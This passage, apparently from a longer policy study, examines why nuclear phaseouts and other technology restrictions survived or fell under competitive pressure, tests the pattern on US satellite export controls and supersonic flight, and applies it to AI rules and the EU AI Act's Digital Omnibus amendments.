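Bans on human cloning have held partly because nobody can do it safely. A government that phases out nuclear power gives up power stations that already work, and it can see what electricity costs in countries that kept their reactors. Most phaseouts schedule the closure of existing reactors and forbid new ones. They ban only production, so people can still import nuclear electricity from a neighbouring country.

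Germany and Belgium passed phaseout laws within a year of each other, and both still had working reactors when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany closed its last reactors three and a half months later than planned. Belgium extended the operation of two reactors by ten years and repealed its law.

### Germany's exit, 2000 to 2023

Germany's Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power since their founding in 1980, entered the federal government with the Social Democrats in 1998. In June 2000 the two parties agreed on a phaseout with the reactors' owners, and a 2002 law put it into effect. The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could move allowances between reactors, so nobody knew exactly when the last reactor would close.

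In 2010 a conservative and liberal coalition under Angela Merkel let Germany's older reactors run about eight more years and the newer ones about fourteen, but kept the ban on building new reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and within months Merkel had reversed the extension. The new law, which took effect in August 2011, closed eight reactors immediately and required the other nine to close by the end of 2022.

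The phaseout might have run into the 2030s without Fukushima. Swire suggested that disasters make the benefits of regulation as visible as its costs, and Fukushima did so from another continent, just after the government had loosened the rule. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the reversal.

By 2022 Germany's three remaining reactors supplied about 6% of its electricity. The liberals in the coalition wanted to keep them running longer, while the Greens would accept only a short reserve period. Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by letting all three run until 15 April 2023 without new fuel, and they closed on that date.

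### How power prices put pressure on a phaseout

In a wholesale electricity market, the cheapest power stations run first, and the most expensive one needed in a given hour sets the price for all of them. Suppose a country needs 50 gigawatts. Wind, solar and nuclear plants supply 40 gigawatts very cheaply, coal plants can supply 15 more at €50 per megawatt-hour, and gas plants charge €100. Coal covers the last 10 gigawatts, so the price is €50.

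If the government closes 4 gigawatts of reactors, coal supplies 14 gigawatts and the price stays at €50. If it closes 8, the cheap plants and coal together supply only 47 gigawatts, so gas has to cover the rest and the price doubles to €100. The effect of a closure on prices therefore depends on how much spare capacity a country has and what fuel that capacity burns. This is one reason studies of the German exit disagree.

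Higher energy prices put a country at a competitive disadvantage when factories elsewhere pay less. A chemical company won't usually abandon a working plant because of one winter of high prices, but it may build its next plant in a country with cheaper power. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech to businesspeople that Germany would need permanent subsidies to bring energy prices down to an acceptable level, and that it could not afford them in the long run, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

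Trade in electricity reduces this pressure. When the cables between two countries have spare capacity, traders buy electricity in the cheaper country until prices are equal. Closing a German reactor can therefore raise French prices slightly too, which narrows the gap in electricity costs between German and French factories, though not between German and American ones. In 2023 Germany imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about twenty years. Some of the imported electricity came from foreign reactors, much as German biologists used stem cell lines from abroad.

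### What the exit cost

The best-known study of the exit's cost is *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly records to estimate how each power station responded to changes in demand, then calculated what the stations would have produced if the reactors closed after Fukushima had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and put the cost to society at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

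Most of that cost was early deaths from air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Dirtier air gives foreign firms no advantage over German ones, so this part of the cost created little competitive pressure. The economists also counted the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste, and found them much smaller than the cost unless people greatly overestimated the danger of an accident.

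The estimate assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if the reactors had kept running. If the exit itself strengthened support for renewables, the cost was lower than estimated. The study also covers the years soon after Fukushima, so its figures don't apply directly to the last closures. German coal generation fell sharply in 2023, although it would probably have fallen further with three more reactors on the grid.

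Studies that look only at electricity prices often find smaller effects. In *Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Brigitte Knopf and colleagues (2014) modeled the electricity market under different assumptions and found that the prices of fossil fuels and carbon dioxide permits changed the electricity price much more than the phaseout did. A forecast of the phaseout's effect can therefore go badly wrong if fuel prices change, though this result doesn't show that closing reactors was free.

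At the other extreme, Jan Emblemsvåg (2024), in *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?*, estimated that Germany spent €696 billion on its energy transition from 2002 to 2022. He argued that it could have cut emissions further for about half the money by keeping its reactors and building new ones. But the total covers the whole shift to wind, solar and biomass, not just the nuclear exit. It also adds subsidies to investment, which probably counts some of the money twice, because investors use subsidies to recover what they spent.

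### The exit and the loss of Russian gas

Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas in 2021 and cut off most of it during 2022. Wholesale electricity in Germany averaged about €235 per megawatt-hour in 2022, when the last three reactors were still running, and about €95 in 2023, the year they closed. The final closures therefore can't have caused the price shock, and any effect they had on prices was small compared with that of gas.

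If Germany had kept the reactors it closed earlier, in the years after 2011, gas would have set the electricity price in fewer hours and the shock would have been milder. But the reactors could not have replaced the gas that heated homes or that chemical companies used as a raw material.

Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) calls Germany's reliance on Russian gas to back up wind and solar power a disastrous bet. That is fair criticism of German energy policy, but it combines the decision to close reactors with the decision to rely on Russian gas. A country could close its reactors without depending on a single gas supplier, or keep them and still depend on Russia for heating.

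### Why Germany has not gone back

In January 2026 Merz called the exit "a serious strategic mistake" and said Germany should at least have kept its last reactors. In March, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, criticized Europe's move away from nuclear power in similar terms and announced new EU money for reactors. Merz replied that Germany could not undo its decision and said "I regret this," according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

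Dismantling has made a return to nuclear power steadily harder. Since 2017 German law has required owners to take closed reactors apart without delay, so a company can't seal one and wait for a friendlier government. Demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and at Gundremmingen in 2025. In *Can Germany restart its nuclear program?*, the journalist Serrao (2026) describes a visit to Emsland, one of the last three plants to close, where workers were taking the reactor apart. The plant had produced more than 400 billion kilowatt-hours since 1988, nearly as much as Germany uses in a year.

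In June 2026 several former plant managers told the government that it could still restart the recently closed reactors. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* reports that they wanted it to halt dismantling, change the nuclear law and simplify permits. Reactors of German design still operate in Spain, Switzerland and elsewhere, they argued, so engineers with the right experience exist. (World Nuclear News belongs to the industry's international association.)

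The managers relied on a study by Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, and Nuklearia, a German group that campaigns for nuclear power. The study found that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors and that their power would be cheap enough to attract investors without subsidies. Both groups favoured a restart, and nobody has tested their cost estimates by rebuilding a half-dismantled German reactor. The managers admitted that under current rules the plants' owners had no interest in running them again.

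Katherina Reiche, the energy minister and a former energy manager from Merz's own party, had given a reason for that reluctance in 2025. She said companies would have to trust that support would last beyond one parliament, and she didn't expect them to invest on their own initiative. Germany had changed its nuclear policy in 2002, 2010 and 2011, so companies have good reason to fear another change. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear* also quotes Reiche as saying that Germany had missed its chance during the energy crisis to extend the lives of its last three reactors.

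Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, defended the exit on its merits in the German Environment Ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026). He argued that it had made Germany safer, that wind and solar power were affordable, and that reactors still needed public money after 75 years. He said small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories, had been "on the horizon for decades". Markus Krebber, head of the energy company RWE, agreed that private companies could not yet invest in them, because no supplier would guarantee a price and a completion date.

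These arguments are stronger against building new reactors than against repairing old ones, which is what the managers proposed. But Germany's obstacles to going back are political as well as physical. A restart would need a majority in parliament, which the conservatives could get only with votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), because the Social Democrats oppose a return. Merz refuses to work with the AfD.

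The argument has continued. In a January speech, Merz said that "power plants are to be built", from which Nuclear Engineering International concluded that Germany was about to build new reactors. Merz probably meant gas plants, for which his government was already planning auctions. In November, Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new direction in energy policy, with nuclear power as a solution.

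### Belgium changed its law, but five reactors still closed

A Belgian law of 31 January 2003 ordered the country's seven reactors to close after 40 years and banned new ones. Parliament later gave some of them ten more years. In 2022 the government began talks with Engie, the French owner, about keeping the two newest reactors running until 2035. Green parties were in both that government and Germany's, so their participation alone can't explain why Germany acted differently.

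Belgium depended much more on its reactors, which supplied about half of its electricity. It also had to persuade Engie to cooperate. The state took half ownership of the two reactors and accepted responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). In May 2025, three months after a new coalition announced further extensions, parliament repealed the 2003 law by a large majority.

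Two reactors, Tihange 1 and Doel 2, nevertheless closed later that year. The repeal removed the legal duty to close them but did not require anyone to prepare them for longer use. Belgium now has two working reactors and five closed ones.

The government wants to buy all seven, but in November 2026 it and Engie postponed their deadline for an outline deal to 12 December because they still disagreed about the price. By then, Prime Minister Bart De Wever had prepared draft laws to take over the plants by force if the talks failed, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). Even after repeal, the government was struggling to get the owner to agree to its terms.

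### Reversals and near-reversals elsewhere

Sweden reversed its phaseout much earlier. After a referendum in 1980, parliament planned to close every reactor by 2010. The country closed only two under that policy, and in June 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. In November 2023 it removed the limits on the number and location of reactors.

Since 2025 Sweden has also offered loans and price guarantees for up to 5,000 megawatts of new reactors. nuclear-news' *A flurry of nuclear developments in Sweden* (2026) reports four applications by June 2026. That month parliament opened more coastal sites to nuclear projects, according to nuclear-news' *Sweden’s Parliament approves reclassification of uranium mining* (2026). Sweden removed its legal barriers well before companies were ready to build, and is now using public money to persuade them.

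In 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, Italy held a referendum on nuclear power and then closed its four reactors. Voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011, soon after Fukushima. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 votes to 51, to a law that gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The law doesn't authorise any reactors. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Italy has long been one of Europe's largest users of electricity from its neighbours' reactors. Those imports helped Italy tolerate the ban for almost forty years.

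Swiss voters banned new reactors in 2017 but let existing ones run as long as they were safe. On 18 June 2026 parliament voted to lift the ban, as News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) reported. Opponents then gathered more than 131,800 signatures to force a popular vote, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is set for 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*. The ban remains law at least until then.

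Taiwan's phaseout shows that changing the law may achieve little. The Democratic Progressive Party, which had opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, wrote a 2025 deadline into law after winning power in 2016. Voters abolished the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government still let each reactor's 40-year licence run out. In May 2025 the opposition, which controlled the legislature, changed the law to allow 20-year extensions, but the last reactor, at Maanshan, closed a few days later.

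On 28 November 2026, about 62% of voters in Taiwan supported using nuclear power and ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains that the result doesn't restart a reactor or automatically repeal the remaining legal provisions on the phaseout. Taipower, the state electricity company, had applied in March to restart the Maanshan plant. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) reports that Taipower still has to finish safety inspections and that the economics minister hopes to reopen the plant as early as 2028.

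Denmark has never had a nuclear power station. Its parliament decided in 1985 to leave nuclear power out of national energy plans, and in May 2025 the government announced a study of newer reactor types. The study did not itself change the 1985 decision.

Austria built a reactor at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open it. Parliament banned nuclear power that year and added the ban to constitutional law in 1999. Repealing it would now take two-thirds of the votes in parliament rather than a simple majority.

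Spain still has seven working reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. The government and the owners agreed in 2019 to close them all by 2035. On 14 August 2026 the government extended the licence of the two reactors at Almaraz to June 2030, instead of closing them in 2027 and 2028. World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying the decision did not change the 2035 date.

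The extension set the governing Socialists against allies on their left and won support from the conservative opposition, according to El Plural's *Almaraz reabre la batalla nuclear* (2026). RTVE's *La prórroga de la central de Almaraz pone en cuestión el calendario* (2026) said it had made the timetable for the other reactors uncertain. The conservatives won the general election on 29 November, so further delays seem likely, though Heatmap News cautions that the vote was not mainly about energy.

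| Country | Latest legal step | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Short extension, November 2022; last closures, April 2023 | Kept, after delays |
| Belgium | Repeal of the 2003 law, May 2025 | Repealed |
| Sweden | End of the phaseout, June 2010; limits on new reactors lifted, November 2023 | Repealed |
| Italy | Enabling law, 23 September 2026 | Repeal begun, rules still to come |
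| Taiwan | Longer licences allowed, May 2025; referendum, 28 November 2026 | Narrowed, no reactor running |
| Switzerland | Parliamentary vote, 18 June 2026; popular vote due 28 February 2027 | Kept for now |
| Spain | Almaraz licence extended, 14 August 2026 | Partly delayed |
| Denmark | Government study announced, May 2025 | Under review |
| Austria | Constitutional ban, 1999 | Kept |

### What best predicts a reversal?

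Whether a country still has working reactors is the best predictor of whether it will get more nuclear power after reversing a phaseout. Belgium, Sweden and Spain could extend licences and keep selling electricity, whereas Italy, which has no working reactors, has to write rules, choose sites and find investors before it can generate any nuclear power. But working reactors don't guarantee a reversal, since Germany had three in 2022 and closed them during an energy crisis.

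Repealing a ban on new reactors is easier than reversing a closure, partly because repeal doesn't commit anyone to building a reactor. The Italian energy adviser Michele Governatori told the Associated Press that the new law would show how little interest private investors had. A country can therefore repeal its ban and still have no new reactors twenty years later.

Referendum results are a poor guide to whether a nuclear phaseout will last. Austria has respected a tiny majority for almost half a century, while Italy's parliament set aside two much clearer votes. Taiwan's government kept to its phaseout even after voters rejected the law behind it. Referendums matter more in Switzerland, where opponents of repeal can force another vote.

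Elections may be a better guide than any of these. Repeal or extension followed a shift to the right in Germany in 2010 and in Belgium, Italy and Sweden, and Taiwan's opposition acted once it controlled the legislature. Spain's left-wing government is an exception. There are too few cases to be confident, and many of the recent decisions are not independent because they came during the same energy crises.

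### Competition, security or climate?

Most of these governments would have wanted their reactors back even if no other country had any, which suggests that they had reasons other than competitive pressure. Gas would still have become scarce after Russia invaded Ukraine, and war in the Middle East would still have raised fuel prices in 2026. Belgium opened its talks with Engie because of the gas crisis, and the Spanish ministry cited both crises when it extended Almaraz.

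Competition played a larger part in Taiwan. The parties behind the referendum argued that makers of computer chips and AI equipment needed steady, affordable power, and some of those companies' main rivals are in South Korea, which has many reactors. But Taiwan's immediate problem was still the cost of imported fuel. Liu (2026) reported in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* that by the end of August 2026 Taipower had spent over NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) more on gas than it would have at prewar prices. Business groups were asking for a nuclear restart and financial help for the state energy companies.

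Climate policy has strengthened the case for reactors by making coal and gas more expensive or less acceptable. Italy's government cites its climate targets, along with energy security and growing demand, as reasons to return to nuclear power. But Germany, Austria and Denmark also have climate targets and chose to meet them without nuclear power, so targets alone don't determine whether a country uses it.

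Other countries' choices also affect phaseouts for reasons that have little to do with prices. DW counts 15 EU states in a French-led group that supports new reactors. Magnuson's theory that laws drift towards the middle would predict growing pressure on the remaining phaseouts, because a government that lifts its ban now joins a large group and can apply for European money. The same pressure might have favoured phaseouts in 2011, when Germany was closing reactors and Italians voted against them.

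## What separates the restrictions that lasted from those that fell

Most of the restrictions faced competition from jurisdictions with looser rules, but only some fell, so that competition alone can't explain which ones lasted. The table compares eight restrictions on six other factors.

"Foreign supply" means that people abroad already offered what the restriction withheld. A government controls its home market if it can detect and keep out products that its own producers are forbidden to make. Organised losers are domestic firms, farmers, scientists or patients who can lobby effectively for repeal. Voters value a rule for its own sake if they would want it even at some cost to the economy. A substitute or exception counts if it gives the losers much of what they want. A rule is hard to undo if repeal alone would not bring the technology back.

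| Restriction | Foreign supply | Home market controlled | Organised domestic losers | Voters value the rule itself | Substitute or exception | Costly to undo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American encryption exports | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | No | Little | No | Narrowed |
| Growing transgenic crops in the EU | Yes | Yes | Divided | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Gene-edited crops in the EU (category 1) | Little yet | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Narrowed from 2028 |
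| American stem cell funding | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Divided | Yes | No | Repealed |
| Making stem cell lines in Germany | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | No | No | Few | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| German nuclear phaseout | Yes | No | Few by 2022 | Divided by 2022 | Partly | Yes | Kept, after delays |
| Belgian nuclear phaseout | Yes | No | Few | Divided | Partly | Partly | Repealed |

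### How well each factor fits

Six of the eight restrictions faced foreign supply. Three of those six lasted and three did not, so foreign supply alone is a poor predictor. It weakens an export ban, as it did with encryption, but often helps a production ban last, as imported soya and stem cell lines did in Europe.

The EU's crop rules are the best evidence that control of the home market matters, because the same institutions kept the rules for transgenic crops, which laboratories can recognise, and loosened them for gene-edited crops that no test can identify. Such control isn't essential, though. Britain's ban on sow stalls lasted even though its pig farmers had no protection from cheaper imports.

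The presence of organised domestic groups that lost out from a restriction fits the outcomes better. All three restrictions that faced such groups fell or shrank, but only one of the other five did, the Belgian nuclear phaseout. Belgium is a real exception, because its government had to offer the reactors' owner generous terms to keep two of them running. British pig farmers are another exception, since they were organised and still didn't win repeal.

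Voter support predicts survival about as well. All three restrictions that voters clearly valued for their own sake lasted. Of the other five, only the German nuclear phaseout did. But this argument becomes circular if we treat a rule's survival as proof that voters wanted it. A fair test would use opinion polls from before the pressure began. Strong voter support also tends to come with weak business opposition, because supermarkets and food companies won't lobby for a product that their customers dislike, so these cases can't show which factor matters more.

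Substitutes and exceptions helped restrictions last in several cases. Imported feed eased the pressure on Europe's crop rules, and embryo testing eases it on the bans on heritable editing. But the US federal limit on stem cell funding ended even though scientists had other funding and foreign partners. An exception may also sacrifice part of the rule's purpose, as imported feed did.

The nuclear restrictions are harder to reverse than all the others. But a restriction that is easy to reverse can still last. Parliaments could quickly repeal their cloning bans, and they haven't.

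The six factors don't include who has the power to change the rule. President Clinton's officials loosened the encryption controls without a new law, and President Obama ended the stem cell limit with an executive order. Lifting most of the restrictions that lasted would have required a vote in a legislature. Belgium's parliament did vote to lift its restriction, so putting a restriction in a statute doesn't guarantee that it will last.

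### Supported or locked in

Some restrictions last because people still want them, and others because reversing them has become too expensive. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether legislators would adopt the rule today if it didn't already exist.

EU governments had a nearly fresh choice in 2015, and 19 of them used their new power to ban an authorised crop. Germany's parliament voted on stem cells again in 2008 and kept the ban on making new lines. China tightened its law after He Jiankui's experiment. All three rules still had active support well after the advantages of less restrictive jurisdictions had become clear.

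The German nuclear phaseout began with that kind of support and later became hard to reverse. Chancellor Merz calls it a mistake but says Germany can't undo it. In Belgium, five reactors remain closed even though parliament repealed the phaseout law.

A rule can also survive through deadlock, even if it has little support and reversing it would cause little disruption. Deadlocked votes among EU governments helped preserve the crop rules. Congress renews the Dickey-Wicker amendment on embryo research each year as part of a large spending bill, which few members would vote down over that one provision.

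Only the supported restrictions are good evidence that a government can withstand competition. A locked-in rule may have survived because the pressure arrived after the power stations had closed.

### A test on commercial satellites

American controls on commercial satellites are a test of this pattern, which was drawn from other cases. European firms sold rival satellites, American makers had active trade associations, few voters cared about the controls, and the government could loosen them without rebuilding anything. If the pattern holds, the controls should have shrunk fairly soon.

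Congress tightened US export controls on satellites in 1999, after two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in the mid-1990s. Engineers from the American companies Hughes and Loral had helped investigate the failures, and legislators feared that their advice had improved China's missiles.

The American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). The bureau also cites an estimate that the controls cost American companies $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. SpacePolicyOnline reported that the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, put the loss at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, which is more than three times as much per year.

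*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) disputes the claim that strict export controls caused the fall in the American share of the satellite market. By 2013 that share had reached a record 69%, while the controls still applied. The earlier fall coincided with the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted several American satellite operators. European satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts had almost vanished from the market before the rules changed, and American investigators found that the most profitable model had contained such parts all along. As late as 2011, William Reinsch, who had earlier run the encryption controls, described the market share as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

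Hoffner also points out that the revenue figures count a satellite when it is launched, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. The high American share of 1996–1998 therefore partly reflects orders from the early 1990s, when strict controls also applied. But the same delay means much of the 2002–2005 revenue came from orders placed around or after the 1999 tightening, so the tightening could still have caused the fall.

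Figures for new orders avoid this problem. Californian companies announced 16 orders for large communications satellites in 1998 and 13 in 2000, while European orders rose from 6 to 16, according to a study by the Satellite Industry Association and a consultancy, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The Californян share of these orders fell from 73% to 45%, mostly because Europeans won more business. The State Department blamed competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation. The controls probably reduced American companies' orders in the first years, but they did not end American leadership.

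The government loosened the controls in November 2014. An item stayed on the munitions list if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers. The official test therefore included foreign availability. An earlier review by the Defense and State Departments had found that some controlled satellites contained no technology unique to the United States (Federal Register, 2013).

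Sales to China remained banned. One commenter asked officials to let foreign companies send satellites to China without an American licence if controlled American content made up no more than 25% of the total. Officials refused in the *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) and kept the threshold at zero. Hoffner argues that keeping the ban on China made it politically possible to loosen the other restrictions.

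The pattern correctly predicts a narrower rule but poorly predicts its timing. The strict controls lasted more than fifteen years, and the government loosened them after American market share had recovered. By then, falling military budgets may have mattered more, because they left satellite makers more dependent on commercial customers. Part of the delay was also legal, since Congress had written the 1999 change into statute and the president couldn't move satellites off the munitions list until Congress gave him that power in 2013.

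### A test on supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud boom. Government test flights over American towns in the 1960s and 1970s provoked a public backlash, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land except with special permission.

The pattern predicts that this ban should last. It covered foreign and American aircraft alike, officials could easily enforce it, and voters had an obvious reason to want it. It mainly hurt Concorde, a British and French airliner whose makers had little influence in Washington, and passengers could take an ordinary jet instead. The ban has lasted more than fifty years, although the FAA could have repealed it without an act of Congress.

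The US ban on supersonic flight over land is now close to changing. If an aircraft flies high enough and only slightly faster than sound, its sonic boom can bend back upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company that wants to build airliners, demonstrated this in February 2025. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

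The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. Pressure at the ground could rise by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, which in NASA's tests produced a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that even in 1973 the agency meant to protect people from booms and did not object to speed itself. If the rule takes effect, the restriction will be narrower but will still give voters the protection they wanted.

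The House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. DLA Piper (2026) reported that the old ban was still in force on 25 August. The FAA aims to finish its new rules by mid-2027.

A better explanation for the change than foreign competition is that engineers found a way to fly at supersonic speed without the harm the ban was meant to prevent, and that an American company now stood to gain. Supporters have cited competition. Troy Nehls, who sponsored the House bill, said it would ensure that the country "doesn’t fall behind our foreign adversaries", according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. But no foreign airline was flying passengers at supersonic speed, so the United States had no customers to win back. The FAA has also declined to wait for an international standard on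 quieter booms, which it doesn't expect before 2031. Edited crops won looser rules in Europe partly for similar technical and commercial reasons.

### How far to trust the pattern

Neither test was blind, because the history of both restrictions was well known before anyone compared it with the table, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to score a factor generously. Six factors that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, and eight restrictions can cover at most eight of them. The eight also aren't independent, because the EU's crop rules appear twice and the German and Belgian decisions came during the same energy crisis.

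These cases are all famous, so they are probably unusual. Historians tend to study restrictions that caused a long fight or collapsed dramatically, and they may overlook rules that industry quietly accepted. Maas warned that technologies people gave up without much argument are also easy to miss. The sample also leaves out rules that governments never adopted, as does most research on regulatory races, and some of those rules might be the best evidence of competitive pressure.

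Whether a restriction seems to have lasted also depends on when one looks. In late 2010 the German nuclear phaseout seemed to be weakening, and a year later it was stricter than ever. In 2008 the American stem cell limit would have looked durable, because it had survived two attempts at repeal. American satellite makers looked badly damaged in 2005 and dominant in 2013.

A larger study should start from official records, so that obscure rules are as likely to be included as famous ones. Researchers could, for example, list every technology restriction that thirty governments adopted, or proposed and then abandoned, between 1970 and 2010. People who didn't know the outcomes would score each rule, using only evidence from before the pressure began. The researchers would then measure how long each rule lasted before the government narrowed, delayed or repealed it, and count rules still in force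 as unfinished cases.

Researchers would also need a comparison group, because governments change laws for many reasons. If 30% of restrictions with laxer rivals fell within ten years, and 25% of similar restrictions without laxer rivals did too, competition could explain at most about five of the 30 percentage points.

### Predictions for AI rules

The pattern is good enough to support some guesses about AI, each of which could turn out to be wrong by the end of 2028.

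- The United States will narrow its controls on AI chips without abolishing them, and will loosen them most for chips that foreign companies can match in quality and quantity. This prediction fails if Washington allows unrestricted sales of its best chips to China before anyone else can match them. It also fails if the strictest controls still cover chips that Chinese companies already sell in large numbers.
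- The EU will keep the AI Act but make further concessions where European companies are the organised losers. The duties for high-risk systems will take effect in some form by August 2028. A repeal of those duties, or another delay beyond that date, would count against the prediction.
- In American states and South Korea, rules against harms that voters easily recognise, such as sexual deepfakes, will last better than duties to write risk assessments or technical documents. If legislatures weaken both kinds of rule equally often, voter support matters less than the older cases suggest.
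- AI rules will not become locked in as nuclear phaseouts did, because repealing one leaves the computers and engineers in place. When a new government opposes an AI rule and has the votes to change it, it should do so within about two years. The prediction fails if such governments usually leave the rules alone because companies have already paid to comply and would rather keep them.

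## The EU AI Act under competitive pressure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mainly a market-access rule. A Californian company that sells an AI system to a hospital in Lyon has to follow it, just as a French company does, and the Act also applies if people in the EU use the output of a system that runs abroad. On 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's most demanding duties were due to begin, a law took effect that postponed them by 16 months, even though the older cases suggest that market-access rules should be fairly secure.

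### How exposed each part is

Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and manipulating them with techniques they can't notice. Competition puts little pressure on these bans because few respectable companies want to sell such systems, and foreign companies can't sell them in the EU either. Companies that break the bans face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

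The duties for high-risk systems are more exposed to competitive pressure. These systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses borrowers, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, a company must assess its risks, check its training data, document how it works, ensure people can oversee it and show that it meets the requirements. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), published while lawmakers were still debating the Act, cited an estimate that such systems made up 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market.

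Within the EU these duties don't put European developers at a disadvantage, but companies that only use AI are less protected from one. Suppose a German and an American carmaker both use software to choose whom to hire, and compete to sell cars in China. The German company has to use a system that meets the Act's requirements, have trained staff oversee it and keep its logs. The American company has none of these duties when it hires in Ohio. The Act is a market-access rule for the makers of hiring software, but for the German carmaker it is more like a production rule. Its organised opponents in Europe are therefore as likely to be manufacturers and banks as AI developers.

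The transparency rules cost much less to follow. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, disclose deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks such as watermarks in AI-generated images, sound and text.

The rules for general-purpose models mostly affect foreign companies, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese (France's Mistral is an exception). Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then also assess and reduce those risks. Because the EU has few such companies of its own to lose, pressure on these rules is more likely to come from foreign governments.

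The Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product goes on sale. A scientist in Paris can therefore develop a system that would be high-risk if sold. The Act gives researchers few legal reasons to leave, unlike Germany's stem cell law, which restricted the research itself.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June.

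The high-risk duties for listed areas such as hiring and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, they moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling identical units without meeting them. Each month of delay therefore allows more systems to qualify. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption probably matters more for machines with fixed software than for online services, which companies redesign often.

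The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. AI that only assists users or makes a product more efficient no longer counts as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. Most of the Act no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission must instead add similar requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Machine makers would then have one set of rules to follow instead of two, but if the new requirements are weaker than the Act's, the change will also reduce protection.

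Other duties became lighter. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. Firms slightly too large to count as small businesses now get some of the simpler procedures that small businesses already had.

The Commission proposed exempting companies working in high-risk areas from registering systems that they themselves judged not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council instead kept the registration duty in a simplified form, according to the law firm Cooley. They also restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to check systems for bias.

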